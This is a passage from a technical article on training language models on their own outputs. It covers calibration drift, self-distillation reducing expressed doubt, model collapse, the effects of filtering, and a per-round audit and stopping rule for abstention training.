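The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

For example, if a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, training on "Canberra" raises the log-odds of "Canberra" by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on "Sydney" lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.7. Averaged over the model's own answers, the change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

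*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) concludes from this argument that growing overconfidence must come from the way developers run the loop. The argument covers only the average update. It implies that there will be no steady drift, but any particular set of samples still changes the model.

A different sampler breaks the balance. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the model's probabilities are squared and rescaled, so "Canberra" comes up 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the time. The average push is then 0.845 × 0.3 − 0.155 × 0.7 = +0.145, and the favored answer gains. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) proves a general version for any sampler that raises probabilities to a power α above 1. The average update then lowers the Rényi entropy,

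H_α(p) = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α),

which measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, tried both kinds of sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on its own unfiltered solutions to mathematics problems and drew each new batch from the updated model. Their score averages the success rates with 1, 8 and 32 attempts over six benchmarks. The original model scored 38.2 at a temperature of 1 and 43.7 at its best temperature. After training, it scored 44.6 when the solutions were sampled at a temperature of 1 throughout, and 55.0 when sampling started at 0.6 and warmed to 1. The cooler start added about 10 points. The 6-point rise with exact sampling, from 38.2 to 44.6, is larger than expected from the zero-gradient argument, perhaps partly because the researchers reported the best-scoring checkpoint.

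So a sampler that departs from the model's own probabilities can be useful. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct on programs it had written at an altered temperature with the unlikely tokens cut off, without checking whether the programs worked. The share of test problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. Both experiments were about accuracy, though, and a model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes less useful.

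### Five rounds on a small model

Sumit and colleagues measured confidence directly. They started with Qwen3-1.7B and turned its reasoning mode off. In each round, the model gave short answers to the same 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all its answers, right or wrong, for two passes, and used the new model for the next round. They ran five rounds and repeated the experiment three times with different random choices.

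They tested every model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option, after correcting for its general bias toward some letters.

The original model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%, so raw ECE is a poor measure of the training's effect. Average confidence could rise by at most 3.7 points, so rising confidence could add little to ECE. Making the model less confident would lower ECE, even if its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

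The researchers therefore first calibrated the original model with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores (logits) by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this turns odds of r to 1 into odds of r^(1/T) to 1. The best value of T averaged 10.5, which would turn a confidence of 99.9% into about 66%. They fitted T on half the test questions and applied the same value to the model from the fifth round. On the other half, they measured average confidence minus accuracy, which they call the calibration drift. A positive drift means the model has become overconfident since its calibrated start.

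| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC changed no more than chance could explain, but average confidence ended about 5 points too high. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015.

The last row matters most for abstention because these are the answers a cautious system would show. Of these 120 answers, a fifth of the 600, the model got 16 wrong before training and an average of 24 wrong afterwards. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, showing only these answers would have scored 104 − 4 × 16 = +40 points before training and 96 − 4 × 24 = 0 afterwards. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, so it can stay nearly the same when the top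 of the ranking gets worse. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically clear drop in all three runs.

### What made the model sharper

The loop departed from exact sampling in two ways. The first was top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95, a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95%. A token with a probability of 96% is therefore always chosen, and training raises its probability further. The share of steps with a token this dominant rose from 73% in the first round to 90% by the end, so truncation becomes more severe as the model sharpens.

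The other departure was to train on each answer twice. On the first pass, each answer is new to the model. If earlier updates have moved the model away from where it started the round, the answers pull it back on average, because they were sampled from that starting model. On the second pass, the model has already moved toward these particular answers, and training on them again moves it further toward them.

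Training a model on its own answers can make it overconfident. As an extreme case, suppose there are 100 questions, and on each the model has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. A developer samples one answer to each and trains the model until it has memorized them all. The model still gives about 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, but it now assigns each a probability of nearly 100%.

To separate the two causes, Sumit and colleagues changed one part of the loop at a time and tracked the model's entropy per token on its own answers.

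| Loop | Entropy lost per round | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 20.5% | +0.049 |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one run) | 14.4% | +0.026 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 11.9% | −0.003 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 5.6% | −0.017 |
| One pass, exact sampling (one run) | none | −0.073 |

Training for a single pass removed most of the sharpening, and adding exact sampling removed the rest, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The researchers attribute most of the effect to repetition. Part of it may reflect the amount of training, because two passes over half the answers take as many steps as one pass over all of them, and halving the answers alone cut the loss from 20.5% to 11.9%. But halving the answers also halves the number of repeated ones, so the experiment can't fully separate repetition from the amount of training.

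The bottom row shows why output entropy is not a reliable stand-in for calibration. The entropy of the model's short answers stayed flat for five rounds, yet the model ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice test.

### What the remedies change

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep recursive training from degrading a model, many of them aimed at overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues tested these:

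- Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 90%.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely.
- Focal loss multiplies the training loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability, so tokens the model is sure of count for little.
- Training on two exact samples per question often gives the model two different answers to fit.
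- Reference mixing replaces half of the model's answers with reference answers.

The table shows the results after five rounds. All the figures are averages of three runs except those in the last row.

| Training | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
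| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% |
| Only the more confident half of answers (one run) | +0.046 | 0.725 | not given |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% in every row. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept the model about as well calibrated as it was at the start, but none gave a statistically clear gain in AUROC. Focal loss and two samples per question did improve AUROC, but they made the model underconfident. Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model is already sure of makes it more confident, while shifting weight toward tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. If so, a single pass mainly weakens the first effect, while focal loss adds the second.

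Focal loss itself may not improve the ranking. The model trained with it had an AUROC 0.022 higher than the model trained twice on half the answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. Training less may explain part of the gain.

Mixing in reference answers is the standard defense against model collapse, in which recursive training loses rare content and later quality. Here it lowered raw ECE by 0.072. Measured from a calibrated start, however, its drift was the largest in the table, leaving the model's average confidence 19 points below its accuracy.

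Keeping only the more confident half of each round's answers had the opposite effect. The drift was +0.046, against −0.003 for a random half, which is the fair baseline. This is a single run with one selection rule, so it is only a warning, but it matters for label-free abstention training because the recipe that Asaria tested also uses the model's most confident answers as targets. That recipe, however, adds "I'm not sure" as the target for doubtful questions and runs for only one round.

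### Recalibrating by matching entropy

If training mainly makes a model too confident or not confident enough across the board, a new temperature can correct it. Fitting one normally takes correctness labels. Sumit and colleagues avoid collecting new labels each round by using the calibrated original model as a guide:

1. Before the first round, fit a temperature on labelled questions so that the original model is calibrated.
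2. Measure the average entropy of its calibrated predictions on a set of questions.
3. After each round, find the temperature that gives the new model the same average entropy on those questions.
4. Divide the new model's logits by that temperature.

Only the first step needs labels. The next table compares ECE after five rounds when the researchers kept the original temperature, matched entropy, or fitted a new temperature using labels. The 8B rows come from single runs of Qwen3-8B.

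| Model and training | Original temperature | Entropy matching | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, standard | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching came within 0.010 of fitting on labels for every kind of training except label smoothing, which trains toward slightly softened targets. It made no difference after standard training, where even new labels barely helped. It is most useful after remedies that overcorrect. With focal loss, it removed most of the excess error, which restored an ordinary level of calibration. It also kept focal loss's better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750 after recalibration, compared with 0.699 for standard training.

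The method probably works here because accuracy hardly changed, so the right average level of uncertainty hardly changed either. If training had raised accuracy from 57% to 75%, holding the model to its old level of uncertainty would have left it underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, describe the same problem in a related method that matches a chat model's predictions to those of its pretrained version. When the two models choose different answers, the pretrained model's confidence refers to its own answer, which is more often wrong. They therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two agree. On the MMLU exam questions, this cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, while a temperature fitted on labels gave a slightly worse 9.8%. A developer whose self-training raises accuracy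 could try the same restriction.

The five-round study provides only limited evidence about abstention training. The remedies were tested on only one small model, and confidence was measured from multiple-choice letters, although the model had trained on open questions. The effects are modest, and the significance tests weren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. Most importantly, the loop had no correctness filter and no "I don't know" targets. Either one adds a training signal that the zero-gradient argument doesn't cover, so several rounds of abstention training could change confidence quite differently.

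### Repeated self-correction

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper often cited on this subject, is mostly about prompting. Two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, answered MMLU questions, then criticized and revised their own answers over several rounds. ECE tended to rise from round to round, and by the fifth round the most confident answers were less accurate. But the models only reread their own text and their parameters stayed the same, so these results don't show what happens when a model is trained on its own text.

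The fine-tuned models in the paper were trained on data from another study, not on data from their own successive rounds. With the same prompting, fine-tuning made Llama-2 more accurate and better calibrated, but it made the reasoning model worse on both measures.

Huang and colleagues also compared calibrating before the first round, after every round, and once at the end. In the abstract they recommend calibrating after every round, but in the introduction, results and conclusion they report the lowest ECE from calibrating once at the end. In the results they also describe the ECE from calibrating every round as relatively high. Calibrating at the end also makes more sense given the five-round study, since a temperature fitted early goes out of date as the model changes.

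### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Self-distillation is a form of self-training in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and extra help, such as the correct solution. The student receives only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The extra help justifies the teacher's certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty without that help.

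In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how self-distillation affects the confidence that models state in words. After self-distillation on science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Both rose in all eight of the paper's comparisons, and the gap shrank each time because accuracy rose more. The paper nevertheless describes this as worsening overconfidence.

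The damage is clearer when answers are ranked by confidence. On tasks that use software tools, Qwen3-8B's average confidence reached 99.6%. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, mostly because nearly all the answers had the same confidence, which meant no threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning in the training text and changes only the stated confidence. For each question, they sample several answers from the student and replace the stated confidence with the share that are right. Eight samples were enough. On the tool tasks, average confidence fell to 69.9%, with an accuracy of 70.6%, and the ranking measure rose to 0.56. On science questions the model became underconfident, stating 38.2% on average while getting 50.0% right. The method normally needs a way to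 grade the samples, so it suits tasks with reference answers or automatic tests.

### Training on solutions without doubt

Reasoning models also express doubt in passing, with remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" A developer choosing training examples might prefer solutions without these remarks, because they are shorter and read better. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on such solutions in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They told each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct solutions. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model solved.

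| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

Every example was correct and came from the model itself, so a correctness filter would have passed them all. With so few problems, chance could partly explain the first three models' drops in score, but the largest model's drop from 80.0% to 43.3% is much harder to explain that way.

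Expressing doubt seems to help by prompting the model to check its work. Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway, and inserted a short expression of doubt that didn't say what was wrong. The models then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. Resuming from the same point without the inserted doubt worked less often, and hardly ever when the cut came near the end.

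These remarks are not a reliable measure of confidence, however. When reasoning models questioned a step without having found an error, the solution had gone wrong only 24% of the time on average. Frequent doubt can be worthwhile even when it is usually mistaken, because a false alarm only adds some text, while a missed error leads to a wrong answer. A developer who counted such remarks to decide which questions the model should decline would reject many right answers.

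### When self-distillation suppresses doubt

The experiment with 800 solutions had no comparison group trained on ordinary solutions, so fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the harm. Much the same team made that comparison in a second paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They first measured how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons with different amounts of help, counting ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

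| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Expressed doubt falls as the help becomes more complete. Doubt words drop from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5, so length alone doesn't explain the change.

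They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct solutions written without help and 800 written with full help. Training on the solutions written without help lowered the model's AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, and raised its AIME 2025 score from 37.9% to 40.0%. Training on those written with full help lowered the scores to 20.2% and 12.7%. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is therefore fairly safe if it wrote them under the conditions in which it will be used.

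The helped solutions were also about six times shorter, so the loss of doubt might not be the cause. To test it separately, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers, with a penalty for each doubt word. The model again did worse, though the decline was smaller than with self-distillation. This is fairly good evidence that losing doubt causes some of the decline, but the penalty also shortened the solutions, so the test doesn't show how much.

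Other researchers had found that self-distillation makes reasoning both shorter and more accurate, for example in chemistry. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests use unfamiliar ones. A model can learn a fixed routine for a familiar type of question and apply it without hesitation, but it is more likely to need to change course on an unfamiliar problem.

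In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning. The smallest training sets harmed performance on unfamiliar test problems the most.

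The loss of doubt also appears in the model's probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average entropy per token fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation and rose to 0.401 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, entropy stayed at about 0.10 after self-distillation, perhaps because that model expressed little doubt to begin with.

Repeating the training makes the problem worse. In the main experiments, the teacher was always the original model. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way toward the student at each update, responses became shorter and accuracy fell further. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the student to express even less doubt. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its count of doubt words only from 8.8 to 31.4 per solution, and the student's accuracy still fell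 substantially.

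## Running and auditing repeated rounds

Any loop that trains a model on its own output can pass mistakes from one round to the next. Over many rounds, this can cause model collapse, in which the model first loses rare content and later loses quality. How fast that happens depends on which data the developer keeps between rounds and how they filter it.

### How rare answers disappear

The simplest example doesn't involve language. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. Suppose each fit uses maximum likelihood, which estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low. On average it is

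(n − 1)/n = 99/100 = 0.99

times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37% of the original. A typical run does worse than that, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. About half of all runs end below roughly 13%.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even when each fit corrects for bias by dividing by n − 1. The expected variance stays constant in that case, but only because a shrinking number of runs have very large variances.

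Answers disappear in a similar way. If a model gives an answer 1% of the time, the chance that it never comes up in 100 samples is 0.99^100, which is 37% again. A model that fits those samples exactly will never give that answer afterwards. If every round fits its samples exactly, eventually only one answer is left. For a model that starts by giving "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, 70% of such loops end with a model that always gives "Canberra" and 30% with one that always gives "Sydney". This is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, which covers only the average update. In a model that rarely abstains, "I don't know" could disappear the same way.

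Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse at predicting real text when later rounds included none of the original text, but only slightly worse when every round included a random 10% of it. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their loop probably lost variety faster than one with exact sampling would.

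### Adding to the original data instead of replacing it

In that experiment, each round's text mostly or entirely replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the earlier text and adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained a fresh model for the next round. When new stories replaced old ones, the error on real stories rose from round to round. When the researchers kept the original stories and every later set, the error stayed level or fell.

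The normal distribution shows why. If each fit uses all the samples so far, including the original 100, each new batch is a smaller part of the total and does less damage. The first fit multiplies the expected variance by 0.99 as before, but the second multiplies it by 0.9975 and the third by 0.9989. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give the limit for batches of n samples, which they credit to Kazdan and colleagues:

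sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

For n = 100 this is 0.984, so the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, however long the loop runs.

Keeping the original data matters, as well as increasing the total. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues increased the total by the same amount using only synthetic stories, performance still declined, though more slowly than when they replaced the data each round. Their theory for linear regression ranks the three approaches the same way. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, logarithmically if the data accumulate but are all synthetic, and only up to a fixed limit if the data accumulate and the originals are kept. Even with the originals kept, the error of an image generator trained on faces still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

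Many loops fall between these extremes. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), for example, describes a loop that keeps up to three recent collections of model output alongside some earlier training data. The proof for full accumulation doesn't cover such a limited history.

Larger models also get worse when trained on their own text. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo-2 models, which are open models with public training data, for three rounds, each on a billion tokens of the model's own text. When the models generated this text without a prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the 7B model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the 13B model. The 7B model's score on Natural Questions fell from 29.0 to 26.0. Training on a billion tokens of real text from the models' next training stage raised the 7B model's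 average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's unchanged, so the training settings didn't cause the declines. The losses are small enough that a developer who checked only one round could easily miss them.

When training a model to abstain, a developer who keeps every round's examples will also keep stale "I don't know" targets. It is safer to keep the original questions and reference answers and write new targets each round. The share of reference answers in the training data also needs monitoring, because adding them can leave a model underconfident.

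### What filtering can and can't prevent

Abstention training also filters the model's output, because it keeps some answers as targets and rejects others. Filtering can make synthetic data much more useful. In an arithmetic task in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator had been trained on only a fiftieth as many examples. With filtering, the new model did better than the generator once selection quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

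*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes repeated rounds of training in which an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The paper proves that, in linear regression, this filtering can reduce error at first by removing noise. Over many rounds, however, the model moves to the center of the range the verifier accepts, which may not be the truth.

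Early gains can reverse. Suppose, for example, that the true value of a quantity is 10, the verifier's range is centered on 11, and the model starts at 8. Each round halves the model's distance from 11.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 8 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 10.81 | 11 |
| Error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |

The first two rounds improve the model a great deal, and every later round makes it worse. The final model is still better than the original, but if the model had started at 9.5, the loop would have doubled its error. A stricter verifier would get the model to 11 sooner without changing where it ends up.

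Yi and colleagues saw early gains and a plateau in real models too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, it was nearly as good as a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. They also trained a small language model to summarize news, keeping only the one-eighth of its summaries closest to the references. It improved for several rounds and then leveled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no meaningful gain.

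One convergence proof for repeated training requires the number of accepted examples to keep growing. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same amount of data in every round improved and then got worse, even though a reward model filtered the data. Increasing the amount from round to round mostly prevented the decline.

Two other proofs about filtering seem to conflict. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs with internal confidence scores, even without any real data. Qiao and colleagues prove that a biased filter can cause collapse even when the developer keeps all the real data. Their filter keeps a fixed share of each round's samples, choosing those closest to a single target. The original data become an ever smaller part of the pool,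 so the model's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero. Their work is meant for institutions, such as hospitals, that can't share records. A hospital that filters synthetic patient records by their similarity to its own will discard realistic records of patients it rarely treats. As a remedy, they propose that several institutions build a common reference without exchanging raw data.

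The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

| Filter | Assumptions | Result over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores from a fixed base model | The base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt | Error stays bounded |
| An outside verifier | Linear regression; the accepted range includes the truth; accepted data keep growing | The model settles at the center of the verifier's range |
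| Closeness to one target | Normally distributed data; the filter keeps a fixed share each round | Variety disappears, even with the original data kept |

The description of the fixed base model comes from Sumit and colleagues, who contrast it with their own loop, in which the model being trained supplied the confidence scores. The researchers also measure different things. Fu and colleagues bound the growth of error, Yi and colleagues ask whether the final error is higher than the first, and Qiao and colleagues track variety. All three results could hold for a model that settled near the filter's target, with bounded error and almost no variety.

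Abstention training with reference answers most resembles the case of an outside verifier, with the references and grader together serving as the verifier. A systematic grading error therefore helps determine where repeated rounds lead. If the references cover only well-known facts, the result on biased filters is also relevant. None of the three analyses covers labels based on the current model's agreement or confidence, because such a filter changes whenever the model does. The little evidence on such filters isn't encouraging. When Nakamura and colleagues filtered the 7B model's text by its predictability under that same model, the average score after one round was between 59.5 and 59.9, no better than the initial 59.9.

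### An audit for each round

Since none of these proofs covers a realistic abstention loop, the developer has to measure what each round does. A reasonable audit runs as follows:

1. Before the first round, set aside questions with reference answers and never train on them or on paraphrases of them. Include some from outside the training topics. Use half to decide whether to continue and keep the other half sealed until the end, because the best of several rounds on one set will partly be the luckiest.
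2. After each round, ask these questions with abstention allowed. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which gives coverage and selective risk.
3. Ask the refused questions again and require an answer. Together with the earlier answers, this gives forced-answer accuracy, the share the model gets right when it can't abstain. It also shows how many refusals were unnecessary.
4. Sample ten answers to every question and record how far they agree and their semantic entropy. Report these separately for questions where the most common answer is right and where it is wrong.
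5. Measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, using both AUROC and the accuracy of the most confident fifth.
6. Use the same grader in every round, and check some of its verdicts by hand.
7. If training continues, sample new answers to the training questions from the current model and redo all the labels.

The combinations are more informative than any one number.

| Reading | Likely problem |
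|---|---|
| Coverage falls, forced-answer accuracy holds steady | Over-refusal, or the start of a collapse into refusing everything |
| Forced-answer accuracy falls | The model is losing knowledge, or giving answers that contradict its own reasoning |
| Agreement rises, forced-answer accuracy doesn't | Training is making wrong answers consistent |
| Entropy nears zero and unrelated questions get the same answer | The model has found an answer that earns reward everywhere |
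| Confidence rises, AUROC and the top fifth hold steady | General overconfidence, which a new temperature can correct |
| AUROC or the accuracy of the top fifth falls | Confidence is becoming less useful for choosing answers, which a new temperature usually can't repair |
| Many refusal labels change when redone | The old labels were stale |

Small differences between rounds may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Comparing two rounds question by question is more precise. If 60 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by 3 points with a margin of error of about 1.9, so the fall is probably real.

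The developer should also fix a stopping rule before training starts. One option is to score each round by the usual rule, with the penalty λ set to the harm an error would do in use, and to stop if any of these is true:

- The score does not beat the best earlier round by more than chance could explain.
- Forced-answer accuracy is below its best earlier value by more than chance could explain.
- The share of answerable questions the model needlessly refuses is above a limit chosen in advance.

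The developer then goes back to the best earlier model, which may be the original. The score alone isn't enough, because a model can raise it by refusing everything. The rule ignores the average training reward. It is cautious and would end a run that was about to recover, but recovery from a collapse can take thousands of steps. The studies described here haven't tested this rule, and its limits are matters of judgement.

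### An invented log in which the reward keeps rising

Suppose a developer has no reference answers for the training questions and uses a majority-vote reward. The deployed system draws ten samples per question and shows an answer only if at least eight agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The forced answer is the most common of the ten. The figures in this log are invented, and counts are per hundred questions from a held-out set of 1,000.

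| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean training reward | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 52% | 54% | 51% | 47% |
| Coverage | 40% | 53% | 73% | 92% |
| Right answers shown | 34 | 42 | 46 | 46 |
| Wrong answers shown | 6 | 11 | 27 | 46 |
| Right answers withheld | 18 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Selective risk | 15% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
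| AUROC of agreement | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Score with λ = 1 | +28 | +31 | +19 | 0 |
| Score with λ = 3 | +16 | +9 | −35 | −92 |

From round 1 to round 3, the system shows 35 more wrong answers per hundred and only 4 more right ones. It can still seem to be improving, because the reward rises in every round and the system withholds fewer right answers. By the end, the samples agree on nearly everything, and their agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is right. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure the consensus trap.

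When to stop depends on λ. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, round 1 improves the score. Assuming the only changes in that round were that 80 of the 1,000 questions went from refusals to right answers and 50 from refusals to wrong ones, the gain is 3 points per hundred questions, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5. The score falls in round 2, so the developer stops and keeps the model from round 1. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, round 1 already lowers the score, and the developer should keep the original model.

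A stricter agreement rule might improve some of the later rounds, but it would help little in round 3, where an AUROC of 0.57 is close to chance.

### Whether uncertainty gives an early warning

In the invented log, selective risk rises in round 1, but forced-answer accuracy doesn't fall until round 2. If real models behaved this way, a developer could stop training before doing lasting damage.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) report something similar in *Continual Calibration*. They fine-tuned five models from three families on sequences of labelled tasks, rather than on the models' own answers. For each question they built a prediction set, a list of the options the model rates as plausible enough, with the cutoff chosen so that the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. They use "coverage" for the share of lists that contain the right answer, not the share of questions a model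 answers. Over seven kinds of task sequence, this share fell by an average of 20.6 points, while accuracy fell by 5.4. For Llama-3 8B on one sequence, it fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy fell by only 3 points.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. In their most dramatic example, training a small model to judge the sentiment of film reviews cut the share on an unrelated task from 87% to 34%, while accuracy on that task barely moved. But the task has three options and the model had been getting 30% right, so it was already guessing and its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

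Much of the damage also came from keeping an old threshold after the model had changed. On the hardest sequence, Llama-3 8B lost 33.1 points with the original threshold but only 1.8 when the researchers refitted it for each task, using 200 held-out examples. Refitting therefore needs little data, and a large drop may show only that the threshold needs updating. Preserving accuracy doesn't remove that need. When the researchers mixed in some examples from earlier tasks, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but the share still fell by 22.8.

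The five-round study by Sumit and colleagues is closer to the loops described here. They designed it to test whether calibration gets worse in an earlier round than accuracy does. They wrote the test into their analysis code before the main runs and counted only changes of at least 0.02. One of the three runs supported the hypothesis, and the other two were undetermined because the raw change in calibration was too small. Accuracy didn't fall in any run, so the study couldn't show whether a change in calibration predicts a later fall in accuracy.

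The evidence therefore supports checking confidence every round, since confidence can change a great deal while accuracy holds steady. The evidence doesn't yet show that such a change predicts a loss of accuracy. If a check gives a bad result, the developer can sensibly start by recalibrating on held-out questions. If selective risk at the chosen threshold then returns to normal, the loop can continue. If the most confident answers are still less accurate than before, the developer should return to the previous round's model.

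### Whether the refusals are well aimed

Coverage and selective risk both change when a model simply becomes more cautious, so it is hard to use them to compare models that refuse at different rates. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

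Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. The researchers estimate the index from two passes, one with refusals allowed and one that forces an answer to the refused questions. This sorts the questions into four groups: refused or answered, and right or wrong. They then assume that each question has a hidden tendency to be refused and a hidden tendency to be answered wrongly, that the two follow a joint normal distribution, and that the outcome depends on whether each tendency passes a cut-off. They find the correlation ρ that best reproduces the four counts and convert it:

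Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

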